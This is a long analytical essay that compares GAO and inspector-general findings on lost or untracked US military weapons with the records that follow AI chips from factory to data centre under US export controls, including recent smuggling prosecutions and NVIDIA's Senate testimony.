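The Pentagon replied that it had kept control of the quantities. It also said, correctly, that no one, including GAO, had confirmed a theft or an unexplained loss. But a service that doesn't know its book balance can't discover a shortage, so the lack of confirmed losses was weak evidence that there were none. However, GAO did not try to reconcile the differences with the staff at each site, and many of those differences may have had innocent explanations.

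In April 1992 an informant told federal agents that someone had moved nine Stinger missiles within an Army depot to make them easier to steal, and that as many as 20 others might already have been stolen this way. An Army investigator found missiles where the informant had described. Pentagon officials later told GAO that depot staff had given a plausible explanation and that no missiles were missing. The officials said they had counted every Stinger at the depot, but they could not produce any record of the count.

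Even GAO's own count might not have caught a dishonest storage manager. The services and GAO told the sites about the visits beforehand, which would have given such a manager time to prepare, and managers showed the auditors where the missiles were.

### What was inside the containers

Staff did not open missile containers during routine inventories, so the auditors opened about 1 percent of them at each site.

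One container had no missile in it. Another held a missile without its launcher tube, and several held missiles whose serial numbers did not match those on the containers. Depot staff believed the missing missile had been destroyed, but had no document to prove it. When the auditors pointed out a mismatch at one site, a maintenance man quickly spray-painted a new number on the container to match the missile inside, and nobody checked whether another missile already had that number.

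The auditors opened only about 850 containers, 1 percent of the 84,558 in the stock, and found one empty. If they had picked the 850 at random, the usual 95 percent confidence range for the number of empty containers in the whole stock would run from about three to about 550. GAO doesn't mention random selection in its account of its method, so even this wide range is only illustrative.

The Pentagon agreed to open a sample of containers in future and to count all the missiles again by serial number. GAO's *Inventory Management* (1997), a follow-up with the same main title, found progress. The department had set a new baseline as of 31 December 1994 and a procedure for recording changes to it. But staff were still adjusting the baseline as they found more missiles and more errors, and GAO's counts still differed from the records. Staff were now opening containers during maintenance checks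 but did not always choose a representative sample, which matters because an insider who knows which containers will stay shut can steal from them.

The current manual still lets counters add up the quantities listed on the outside of banded weapons crates and open a crate only if it shows signs of tampering. As with the UN's seals, the count is then reliable only if the bands reveal any tampering.

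GAO's 1997 report found no evidence that terrorists had stolen missiles or explosives from military arsenals, but the military's own personnel had stolen grenades, TNT and plastic explosive. During the earlier audit, GAO staff watched a guard find two new boxes of small-arms ammunition hidden in a rubbish truck. The guard removed the boxes, logged the incident and let the driver leave without asking any questions.

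### The last entry in the ledger

A thief might prefer to take a weapon that is due for disposal, because people already expect it to leave the inventory. For GAO's *Defense Inventory* (1999), auditors visited seven defence organisations and reviewed 107 disposals of surplus firearms, sensitive equipment and medicines. They could account for the items in 104 of them.

The three disposals they could not trace were of a computer for an aircraft's electronic defences, a simulator for testing early-warning systems, and a batch of 18 computers that guide torpedoes. The Pentagon believed all of these items had been destroyed, but had no documents to show it. The 107 disposals were at a few selected sites, so three out of 107 isn't a loss rate for the armed forces. It is a little worrying for tracking AI chips, though, that all three cases involved electronics rather than firearms.

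At three of the seven organisations, staff did not always follow the controls. The same person sometimes moved the goods, destroyed them and kept the record. Certificates of destruction were missing, and shipping documents did not always include serial numbers.

Clerks had also been using the wrong code when their organisation destroyed surplus firearms or medicines itself, recording the goods as shipped to a disposal office. Over 12 months they did this with nearly $99 million worth of goods. Comparing the shipments with the disposal office's receipts would have shown that none of the goods had arrived. The error was probably harmless in most cases, but a weapon stolen on its way to a disposal office would also have appeared in the records as a shipment with no receipt.

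### How many guns are missing?

In 2011 the Associated Press (AP) asked how many firearms the US armed forces could not account for. The central register was supposed to hold the answer, but the AP had difficulty getting it, according to its account carried by the public broadcaster WHYY. The Army refused to release any records in 2013, and its lawyers conceded nearly four years later that the records should be public. In 2019 the Army released seven pages listing 288 firearms over six years. For several of those years the pages listed a single missing weapon. Charles Royal, who ran the register until 2014, called the pages "worthless" after reading them.

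The reporters compared serial numbers in the release with Army criminal investigation files and found 19 missing firearms that were not in the register's data. One was a machine gun that a National Guard unit in Wyoming had reported missing in 2014. The Army may have left some of the 19 out of the release even though the register contained them. The Army could not explain the discrepancy.

By the end of 2021 there were four different figures, all from official records. The AP reported the rest that December in an article carried by Fox News.

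| Record | Period | Firearms lost or stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Central register, as released in 2019 | Six years | 288 |
| Summaries of closed Army criminal cases | 2010s | 230 |
| Internal Army memos | 2013–2019 | 1,300 |
| Army search of records by hand, 2021 | 2010s | 469 |

Differences in period and definition can't fully explain why the counts disagree. The memos list 1,300 losses in seven years, while the later search found only 469 in the whole decade. The Army said the memos could include duplicates and weapons lost in combat. It did not say which weapons it had excluded or why, so the AP could not check the lower figure. The count from the criminal files is certainly too low, since they omit open cases and even some major closed ones.

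The AP counted at least 2,000 firearms lost or stolen across all the services from 2010 to 2020. The Pentagon counted about 1,540 from 2010 to the summer of 2021, and a spokesman said most had been recovered. Some of the gap comes from differing definitions. The Marine Corps reported only 31 unaccounted-for firearms because it excluded any that vanished in a combat zone, even a rifle that fell off a vehicle. The Navy relied on the register and reported no stolen shotguns, although its own investigators had files on several.

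Some of the losses were plainly thefts, such as when a thief took six M4 assault rifles and ten pistols from an Army Reserve centre in Worcester, Massachusetts. No audit was needed to discover that those were gone. In most of the unresolved cases, a gun's serial number is on a list but nobody can find the gun.

The AP's reporting led to reforms. Congress ordered the Pentagon to report weapons losses to it every year, so official figures newer than 2021 ought to exist. It also made the Secretary of Defense responsible for reporting confirmed thefts to the FBI's database. The Army replaced its paper loss reports with the digital form that it made compulsory in 2023, and began work on an app to search each service's own property records when the police ask about a gun. In doing so, it tacitly admitted that the property books were more reliable than the register. The register has since gained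 a module in a wider Pentagon property system, and the Defense Logistics Agency's *Small Arms / Light Weapons Registry Management* (2026) is the user manual.

The US military has had trouble following its own rules. In a sensitive report of September 2018, later published in part, GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps make sure they completed the required security inspections where they stored the most sensitive ammunition, and the Pentagon agreed.

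### Is that a lot?

GAO's *Military Small Arms Management* (1995) says the Army reported fewer than 250 small arms lost, missing or stolen between 1990 and 1993, roughly 60 a year. GAO judged that these losses were not extensive relative to the Army's total inventory, but were still a concern. Federal, state and local police told GAO they had come across few, if any, military small arms in their investigations.

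The later figures look similar as percentages. Pentagon officials told the AP that they could account for more than 99.9 percent of their firearms. The armed forces have millions of firearms, and 0.1 percent of two million is 2,000, so the official percentage is compatible with the AP's total. Both imply rates well above the 95 percent that GAO's experts recommended for company warehouses.

Whether 99.9 percent accuracy is good enough depends on what someone could do with a few missing items. A register of one million AI accelerators with the same accuracy could be wrong about 1,000 chips, more than the roughly 570 needed to reach the licensing threshold in the November rule.

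Reported losses can also be a misleading measure of actual losses. When nobody notices a loss at the time, the unit usually finds it later by counting, so a unit that counts badly will report fewer losses. The Fort Stewart division did not always enter new weapons in its books, so it could have lost some of them and reported nothing. If the 2021 reforms worked, reported losses may well have risen at first. The police evidence from 1995 is more useful here because it doesn't depend on the Army's records, but it covers only weapons that turned up in investigations.

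No one can say how many weapon losses the counts have prevented, because there is no comparable army that doesn't count its weapons. The closest thing to an experiment is the Gulf War, when the US Army suspended its normal accounting from 18 January to 15 March 1991. Units could record the net result of many movements without recording each one. Army officials told GAO that combat units took what they wanted at the port of entry, and that someone found a load of Stinger missiles unguarded by a road.

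The Army said it had shipped 6,373 Stinger missiles to the Gulf, fired none and brought 6,373 back. But when officials compared serial numbers, they found that 40 of the missiles sent had not come back to any known location. The Army could not establish who owned 1,400 of the returned missiles, because it had no complete list of what it had sent. The total also left out 106 missiles that one unit had taken against instructions, and one that was damaged and then destroyed in the Gulf.

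The Marine Corps was more careful, counting missiles at the ports and putting guards on the vehicles, but it lost track of the missiles once units began sharing ammunition. It didn't compare serial numbers afterwards, so it could not be certain that every unfired missile had come back.

There are reasonable grounds for suspending the paperwork in a war. *From Regulation to Reality* (Besaw, 2026), by an Army officer who writes supply policy, argues that strict rules can force commanders to choose between following procedure and completing the mission. The Army has been loosening some of its rules for that reason. It may not have lost any missiles because of the suspension in the Gulf, since the 40 unmatched serial numbers could all be clerical errors. The Pentagon pointed out that a missing serial number does not mean a weapon is missing. But it also conceded that nobody could ever reconstruct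 which units had held which missiles, so the Army cannot show that it got them all back.

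## What happens to the ledger when weapons are held by someone else?

After the Gulf War, the US Army could not work out which of its units had held which missiles, even though it could order any unit to open its stores and count. It has less power over a repair firm, and even less over a foreign army. The Pentagon sends weapons to both, and auditors have checked how well it tracks those weapons. Their findings are the closest military parallel to exported AI chips, because in both cases the government trying to keep track doesn't control the building where the items are stored.

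### Ammunition at the repair shop

The Army sends missiles and rockets for repair to sites that private contractors own and run. In September 2024 these sites held $966 million of ammunition, which here includes whole missiles such as the Stinger. The Army must record each arrival in its own system within two or three business days and keep the shipping and receiving papers. GAO's *DOD Financial Management*, published in September 2025, estimates that the Army had not properly accounted for about 95 percent of its records of this ammunition.

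That 95 percent is the share of sampled records that the Army had not kept properly, not the share of missiles that were missing. The auditors drew 94 records at random from 1,371 and found problems with 89. Some gave the wrong location and others lacked a serial number. The Army also lacked complete shipping or receiving papers for 89 of the 94. The five records that passed were all for Patriot missiles. The web summary of GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2025) applies the 95 percent to "the ammunition", which is less precise and sounds much more alarming.

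The auditors visited a contractor's site in Camden, Arkansas, and looked for 102 items that should have been there. They could not find 27. The contractor said it had shipped all 27 before the visit, but the Army could produce documents for only ten. The auditors then chose 18 items at the site and looked for them in the Army's records, but could not find 13. They chose the items by judgement, so the results can't be generalized to the whole stock. Still, like the unrecorded rifles at Fort Stewart, the 13 unrecorded items could disappear without the ledger showing a loss.

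The auditors took the 102 items from the contractor's own list because most of the Army records they chose for this test had no serial number. A dishonest contractor could leave a stolen missile off such a list, although GAO does not suggest that this one did.

The Army was not sure which sites held its ammunition. In March 2024 it named five sites. In July its system still showed five, but officials said that only three were active and that they were clearing out old records for the other two. In October they found that the contractor in Tucson, Arizona, had returned its ammunition, which left two active sites. One record listed a missile as waiting for repair in Tucson since February 2012.

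Until February 2025 the Army had no procedure for comparing its records with the contractors'. It now requires a monthly reconciliation, but the instructions don't specify which details staff should compare, so a clerk could check the quantities and ignore the serial numbers. They also don't explain how to resolve old entries whose paperwork no longer exists. The Army accepted GAO's recommendations, and GAO lists both as open.

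### Equipment that had already gone back

The Air Force lends contractors test equipment, tools and vehicles. GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2026) covers three of the systems that track them, and the worst was the Stock Control System, known as D035. According to the report's opening page, auditors could not locate 18 of 96 items at a site in Florida and 58 of 104 at one in Texas. Those totals combine two tests. The auditors looked on the floor for items listed in the ledger, and they also checked whether items they found on the floor were in the ledger. A failure in the second test means that a record is missing, since the auditors had already located the item.

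| Result | Reliance Test & Technology, Florida | Standard Aero, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger entries with errors | 14 of 58 | 31 of 68 |
| Of these, items actually missing | 0 | 11 |
| Items on the floor that auditors could not match to the ledger | 4 of 38 | 27 of 36 |

All 14 errors in Florida involved equipment that the contractor had already returned. Air Force policy requires a team to plan each return and tell the loan control officer, who then clears the loan from D035. The responsible office never set up the team, and contractors dealt directly with logistics staff. The ledger therefore still showed the equipment on loan, and the Air Force risked buying more of what it already owned.

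D035 also had no field for serial numbers. If a contractor holds five identical signal generators and returns one, the Air Force can't tell which entry to close. The auditors had to use serial numbers that the contractors had created. The Air Force says it is adding serial numbers to D035, and an official said it plans to move the records to another system that already has them.

The other two systems did much better. GAO verified all 187 aircraft pods on record at a Raytheon plant in Tucson, and found every item it sampled from a system that covers trucks and other vehicles. So a ledger can stay accurate when someone else holds the equipment. Serial numbers probably helped, but trucks are also harder to lose than small parts like torque adapters.

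### How the United States follows weapons abroad

The Pentagon checks on weapons it has transferred to other governments through a programme called Golden Sentry. Routine end-use monitoring requires regular visits to the recipient's installations, according to Federal Times (2024). Enhanced monitoring adds a check of every serial number. It applies to items that contain sensitive technology, are especially vulnerable to diversion, or could have serious consequences if misused. These items include Stinger and Javelin missiles and night-vision devices, but not ordinary rifles.

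The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024), by the Pentagon's internal watchdog, sets out the procedure:

1. The recipient government agrees to conditions on use and storage, and promises not to pass the weapons on without written American consent.
2. The US service that supplies the weapons sends their serial numbers to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which enters them in a database under the recipient's name. Since December 2022 the service has had to do this before shipping anything to a war zone.
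3. American officers posted to the country check every serial number within 90 days of arrival. The programme also requires them to assess the security of the storage sites.
4. They repeat the serial-number check every year. The database marks an item as "delinquent", or overdue, if either deadline passes without a check.
5. The recipient reports weapons that its forces have fired, lost or had destroyed, and American officials move them to an inactive list.

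The recipient can therefore take an item off the active list by reporting it gone. The Office of Ordnance had the same problem with its gunners, who themselves reported how much powder they had fired.

### Iraq and Afghanistan

The programme that armed Iraqi forces after 2003 operated outside these rules. Congress had funded it separately from traditional military aid, and Pentagon officials told GAO that the usual accounting requirements therefore didn't apply. Commanders issued orders in 2004 to record serial numbers and obtain a signature for each handover, but didn't require anyone to combine the records. The orders had lapsed by November 2005, though officials couldn't give GAO the exact date because they had lost it in a computer failure.

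GAO's *Stabilizing Iraq* (2007) compared what the former commander of the training mission said it had issued by September 2005 with the mission's property books.

| Item | Commander's figure | Property books | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AK-47 rifles | 185,000 | 75,000 | 110,000 |
| Pistols | 170,000 | 90,000 | 80,000 |
| Body armour | 215,000 | 80,000 | 135,000 |
| Helmets | 140,000 | 25,000 | 115,000 |

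The figure of 190,000 weapons for which the Pentagon could not fully account is the difference between the first two rows, both of which are American figures. It did not come from a count in Iraqi barracks. GAO could not fully establish how reliable the commander's figures were. If he overstated how many weapons were issued, the true gap was smaller.

Former officials blamed a shortage of staff, a distribution network that did not fully work until mid-2005, and the rush to equip forces already in combat. Bryan Whitman, a Pentagon spokesman, added that many of the weapons came from the battlefield and had no serial numbers. He also said that the lack of a "strict paper trail" did not mean Iraqi forces weren't using the weapons as intended (Garamone, 2007, *Department Reviews Accountability Procedures for Iraqi Weapons*).

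Whitman was right that a rifle doesn't disappear because a clerk fails to file a receipt. But the missing receipts also meant the Pentagon could not show that the Iraqi forces had received the weapons. If police had found one of the unrecorded rifles in a criminal's house, they could not have used the property books to find out which Iraqi unit had lost it.

The mission's records did improve. It set up central property books in December 2005. In June 2006 it began putting more effort into collecting receipts, and that July it started sending serial numbers to the Pentagon's small-arms register. But in January 2007 the book for Iraq's defence ministry was still a spreadsheet with 227 columns and 5,342 rows, which staff searched for mistakes by hand.

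In Afghanistan, Pentagon auditors found that some weapons' serial numbers were recorded incorrectly and others were never entered in the central register, according to Federal News Network's *Tracking Weapons*. The article doesn't give the number of weapons affected, so the problem's scale can't be compared with Iraq's. There is firmer evidence that weapons in Afghanistan were diverted. The Intercept's *The State Department Isn’t Telling Congress When U.S. Weapons Fall* (2025) reports that large quantities of American-supplied small arms and vehicles there ended up on regional black markets.

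### Ukraine: from 60 percent overdue to 12

Enhanced monitoring applied in Ukraine, but it relied on American officers being able to visit the stores. In February 2022 the United States evacuated most of its embassy staff and suspended the inspections, just before thousands of weapons subject to this monitoring began to arrive. From July, American staff counted some of them at logistics hubs in a neighbouring country. Missiles often went to the front within days of reaching Ukraine, and staff could not safely count them there.

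By 2 June 2023 Ukraine had received $1.699 billion worth of monitored items, and checks were overdue on $1.005 billion worth of them. By number, 60 percent of the items were overdue, down from 87 percent that February. The published report blacks out the number of items, but *US Improperly Tracks Nearly $2 Billion in Weapons for Ukraine* (Burrow, 2024) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 40,000, which would mean roughly 24,000 were overdue.

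A year later, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found only 12 percent overdue in May 2024, although the value of the monitored items had risen to $2.6 billion. Several changes helped. The American services sent serial numbers earlier, and in a sample of 141 items that came directly from the United States, 137 were in the database within 45 days of transfer. Staff at the hubs were better trained. Ukrainian forces also now counted the weapons themselves and reported the results every quarter, which was probably the largest change.

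Some of the improvement came from removing weapons from the list. Two-thirds of the items still overdue in April 2024 had entered Ukraine in 2022, and nobody had ever counted 91 percent of those. Over half of the uncounted items were expendable, such as Javelin and Stinger missiles, and the evaluators thought Ukrainian troops had probably fired many of them. When Ukraine reported a missile as fired, American staff marked it inactive, so it no longer counted as overdue. That entry is correct if the report is true, but the Americans usually had no wreckage to inspect.

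Some of the reports were wrong. Ukrainian forces had listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or fired, then found them in a later count. These look like honest mistakes, since a thief would be unlikely to put the items back on the list. But they show that a weapon could be recorded as gone while it was still in storage, and the records would look the same if someone had sold it.

The evaluators interviewed 13 American offices that count weapons in other countries, and 11 wanted to allow self-reporting in peacetime too. One official had to visit more than 50 locations a year. The DoD Office of Inspector General wanted more analysis of the risks first, and noted that Americans would still have to visit the sites and check some of the weapons. Combining self-reporting with these checks seems a sensible compromise, provided the recipient doesn't choose which weapons the Americans check.

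Officials don't expect the Ukrainian records to become fully accurate while the war lasts, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site. Records can also be incomplete before a war starts. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) examined the same programme in a country with a long-standing American presence. The Pentagon had records for only 69 percent of the monitored items there before the Gaza war. By November 2024 the share had fallen to 44 percent, according to Defense News (2025).

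### When the first recipient passes weapons on

Ukraine also received American weapons from other countries that had bought them. The State Department has to approve such a transfer, and the Pentagon then has to move the serial numbers from one country's list to the other's. Often nobody told the Pentagon's database staff about these transfers. State Department officials said they had stopped sending the staff the approvals because the documents introduced errors into the database.

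In a sample of 175 items that other countries sent to Ukraine, 52 had no inventory data. Staff had entered another 50 only after Ukrainian forces counted them or the paperwork turned up. Only one of the 50 Stinger missiles in the sample had a record of an initial count. Nine of the 13 American offices in the sending countries said they had no part in the transfer decisions. The same problem arises when the first buyer of an AI chip resells it, because the move has to appear in the seller's records, the new holder's records and the register.

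After the State Department approved the transfer of a batch of Stinger missiles to Ukraine, somebody entered the approval in the database as if it were a receipt, and the batch appeared under Ukraine's name in September 2023. By May 2024, the database still had no inventory for 99 percent of the batch. An American official in the sending country believed the missiles had never left.

### Uncounted and diverted

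An overdue Stinger in the Ukrainian database might therefore have been fired or stolen, or it might be in a trench or still in another country's warehouse. To show diversion, an investigator needs evidence that someone without permission has the weapon, and a missed count doesn't provide it. The DoD Office of Inspector General's 60 percent figure measures late checks. The office said that looking for diversion was beyond the scope of its first evaluation, and that its criminal investigators were pursuing allegations separately.

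The records of suspected misuse don't measure diversion any better. Since 2019 the Pentagon has flagged more than 150 incidents that might have broken the conditions on American weapons, and the State Department has reported three violations to Congress, according to The Intercept's account of a GAO report from September 2025. The flagged incidents can involve improper use or poor security as well as diversion. There may have been more than three reportable violations, because the State Department had no formal procedure for deciding what to report. It also hadn't told Pentagon staff abroad what to flag, so they relied on their own judgement. GAO found that one incident led to a full review of the documents, while a similar one led to no action.

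## What records follow an AI chip from factory to data centre, and where do they stop?

The United States has no database of AI accelerators comparable to the one the Pentagon keeps for Stinger missiles, though even that one may list a missile under the wrong country. Each company that handles a chip keeps its own records, mainly to bill the next company. Companies that trade directly with each other tend to check that their figures match, because otherwise one of them loses money. Once the last buyer has paid, nobody has a commercial reason to keep checking.

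The table describes ordinary practice, which varies between firms. A module is a chip already mounted on its circuit board.

| Custodian | Usual record | What it identifies | Who matches it with the next receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Production batch | Wafer | Packaging plant, chip designer |
| Packaging plant | Output and test results | Chip | Chip designer |
| Chip designer | Serial numbers, sales | Chip or module | Server maker |
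| Server maker | Parts fitted in each server | Server and its modules | Distributor or buyer, usually by server |
| Distributor | Order, end-user statement, payment | Server | Buyer |
| Freight forwarder | Addresses, weight, number of boxes | Shipment | Whoever signs for delivery |
| Customs | Declared goods, value, destination | Shipment | Often nobody |
| Data-centre operator | Equipment list | Server or rack | Nobody, unless a supplier or official visits |
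| Cloud tenant | Account, payment, hours of use | No physical item | Nobody |
| Repairer or second-hand buyer | Part received or sold | Tray, module or server | The two parties to the deal |

Governments routinely see customs declarations and licence applications. They usually have to ask for the rest.

### From the wafer to the server

NVIDIA designs its chips but pays other firms to make them. A foundry prints the chips on silicon wafers, and a packaging plant cuts up the wafers, mounts each chip with its memory and tests it. US law at this stage focuses mostly on who designed the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging plants to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. As Morrison Foerster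 explain, the November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to show this, depending on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered.

This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own chips made in a third country, but it does nothing about a genuine NVIDIA chip that is lost or diverted later.

A finished GPU has a serial number that software can read, as the Lenovo service manual showed. Since the H100, launched in 2022, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have also held a private cryptographic key. The chip can sign a message with this key, and anyone with the matching certificate from NVIDIA can check the signature. NVIDIA added the key so that cloud customers could confirm they were using a genuine GPU. Because the key is designed never to leave the chip, it could also serve as a serial number that is much harder to copy than a sticker. The signature alone doesn't show who owns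 the chip or where it is.

The server maker can record which GPUs went into which server. After that, most people in the chain handle closed boxes.

### The buyer's word

A company that sells AI servers abroad may ask the buyer to sign a statement saying who will use them and where, but the buyer can lie. *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, a Department of Justice press release from March 2026, gives an alleged example. In October 2023, one of the three defendants allegedly ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, for about $170 million on behalf of a company in Thailand. The defendant signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China, which prosecutors say was a lie.

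The order failed because the server maker and the chip maker checked the buyer. The defendant asked the server maker to add two associates to an email thread, and the server maker noticed that one of them had a company based in China and that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. The chip maker then tried to verify the Thai end user and could not. The buyers had already paid more than $20 million. A second order, for 500 servers and with another signed statement, also fell through. The companies' checks are encouraging, although the first warning sign was a careless email. The defendants are presumed innocent.

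In other cases the paperwork was good enough to pass. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions against 14 defendants. In one, the alleged buyer of the GPUs was Janford Realtor, a firm that had never completed a property deal. In another, shipments left the United States labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, with papers that looked valid, when neither destination required a licence.

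### What a licence records

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text of a rule that took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. (The text calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order.) The rule also covers re-exports to these countries from elsewhere and transfers from one holder to another inside them. Covering transfers adds a new step to the custody chain, because a Malaysian firm that resells a server to another firm in Malaysia now needs written permission from Washington. American officials will mostly learn of the sale only if the seller applies.

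Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need these licences if the supplier reports the transaction. An American cloud company therefore doesn't need a licence to fill a data centre in Malaysia with AI chips.

Licences cover a quantity of chips. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US regulations, applicants for AI chip licences as of August 2026 had to attach a purchase order, and officials would generally license no more than the quantity on it. Applicants also had to state the total processing performance of the goods, but neither that figure nor the quantity identifies a particular chip.

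Exporters have long had to keep their records for five years and produce them on request. Once investigators have a reason to start, these records help them rebuild a chain of custody one company at a time.

The most demanding paperwork applies to chips that go to China lawfully. The January 2026 policy for NVIDIA's H200 requires licensees to identify and document downstream users, restrict resale and disclose prospective remote users, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026). The January rule (Federal Register, 2026) also keeps a presumption of denial for transfers of these chips within China, so lawful buyers are unlikely to get permission to pass them on. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can properly audit compliance once the chips are in China.

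The same policy sends chips made in Taiwan through an American testing laboratory on their way to China, so that the United States can collect a 25 percent tariff. The laboratory would be an obvious place to record every serial number.

### Thirty servers declared as electric components

Since 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or ship them through the country. On 15 October 2026 customs officers inspecting a free trade zone at the main airport found 30 servers without a permit. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the servers were travelling from one Asian country to another. Their papers described them as electric components.

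A permit system can't do much about servers declared as electric components. In this case, it gave customs a legal reason to hold the servers, but officers had to inspect the goods to find them. Comparing the declaration with the first country's export declaration might also have exposed the mismatch, if the export declaration said "servers". If that was also false, the two records would have matched. The airport's customs director declined to name the country of origin or the destination.

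Malaysian officials link the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June in which they seized 72 servers. The two seizures total 102 servers, or 816 GPUs if each server held eight, not counting any shipments that customs missed.

Smugglers can also relabel the goods. In one of the American cases, prosecutors in Houston allege that people at a US warehouse replaced the NVIDIA markings with labels for SANDKYAN, a brand that doesn't exist. A customs officer checking the labels would have found nothing to connect the boxes with NVIDIA's sales records. The GPUs inside would still have had their original numbers and keys, but nobody at a port powers up a server to check them. The November licence requirement doesn't prevent this either, since a sale inside the United States generally needs no export licence, and people who relabel goods to smuggle them out are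 unlikely to apply for one.

### Seventy-four out of 130

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people. The prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with NVIDIA's B300 chips entered China, EconoTimes reports. At eight GPUs per server, that would be 592 chips.

If an honest seller had supplied all 130 servers, its ledger would show them sold, delivered and paid for, and the buyer's receipt would match. Every entry in both companies' books could be true and 74 of the servers could still end up in China, because the diversion happens after the last entry that both companies share.

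The figure of 74 also comes from a criminal investigation, and investigators have powers that auditors lack. The other 56 servers may never have left Taiwan, may have gone somewhere else, or may have crossed without leaving enough evidence for a charge. A stocktake at the declared address would have been a cheaper way to find out that servers were missing, but it would not have shown where they had gone.

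### Inside the data centre

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) set up a scheme to approve foreign data centres in advance, so that exporters don't need a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that an exporter must get an end-use certificate from the data centre before the first shipment. Companies that re-export chips to approved sites must report the name and address of each recipient, any intermediaries, and the quantity and value of the goods. An approved company may move chips within a country only to another of its own approved sites.

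These are sensible custody rules, but the reports are still by shipment. Another condition came closer to a proper transfer record by requiring some approved companies to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. CustomsMobile shows that it was still in the regulations in August 2026. It came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Commerce Department never enforced and largely removed this November, so it has probably gone.

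Records are sparsest for cloud tenants, who rent computing time and never handle a chip. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, BIS decided in 2009 that export controls didn't cover providing computing power through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014. Until last month, therefore, a data centre could lawfully rent chips to a company even if shipping them to that company's country required a licence.

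The November rule narrows this gap. It requires a licence above the threshold of 12 million units even when the tenants arrive after the chips, and even when the current owner had no part in the original export. Data centres already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get one. Operators now have to find out who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, which few equipment ledgers record. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays, are exempt. An operator that uses the exemption will need to know what a tenant is running as well as who the tenant is.

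Customers who rent chips are in one respect easier to track than chips that are shipped. Tang and Tran point out that cloud companies already meter usage for billing and can, in principle, cut off access in real time. But they also cite reports of China-linked customers who hid behind intermediaries, and warn that a customer can split a large job into many small rentals. If ten clusters can share the work, regulators may need a threshold ten times lower, which would also cover many harmless users. The November rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, but a company that rents a little less than the limit from each of several unrelated operators might still escape it.

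Repairs and resales add smaller gaps. When a technician replaces a four-GPU tray, the rack keeps its label but four of its chips have changed. Somebody has to update the equipment list and account for the old tray, which may be repairable. Tang and Tran say American data centres are already retiring H200s, which Chinese buyers need a licence to import. A retired chip may be as easy to lose as the surplus electronics that GAO could not trace.

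### What NVIDIA knew about its customers

NVIDIA is better placed than most governments to ask where its chips are, because its customers want to keep buying from it. Its experience with Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, shows the limits of that influence. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, testified about Megaspeed to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (NPR, 2026) reports that Huang became aware in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. NVIDIA later inspected Megaspeed's data centres. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Huang's impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

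NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, at least five months after Huang heard of the investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. An armoury custodian who kept an auditor away from certain crates would have to explain why, but Megaspeed was a customer rather than a custodian of NVIDIA's property, so NVIDIA's main sanction was to stop selling to it.

Criticism of NVIDIA's checks had been building for months. In June, the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026) published a letter from Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, saying that recent smuggling cases raised serious questions about the company's practices. Chen (2026), in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*, reported the tighter checks on 1 July and linked them to investigations that included the Super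 Micro prosecution. Even so, by October US officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in NVIDIA's due diligence, according to Dent (2026) in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*.

In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) replied for NVIDIA that it had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had a new committee on national security and export controls. The company has also deployed software called Fleet Intelligence, which helps identify where chips are. Huang argued that no company could stop smuggling alone, and said he believed NVIDIA had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

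That last assurance is weaker than it sounds, because a supplier that asks few questions will have few suspicions and can truthfully say it never sold to anyone it suspected. The Pentagon made a similar argument about its missiles when it said nobody had confirmed a theft. At the hearing, Huang admitted publicly for the first time that smugglers had taken NVIDIA's chips to China, which the company had long denied. Warren accused him of misleading the public, and he replied that he had believed what he said. He also told senators that NVIDIA, like them, was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from media reports. This may be his most useful statement about custody, because NVIDIA apparently had no knowledge of its own beyond its customer.

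Senators also asked about Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang denies passing on sensitive information, but a chief executive shouldn't have private ties to a customer his company is supposed to vet. The new compliance officer will report to the board as well as to Huang, which makes vetting a little more independent.

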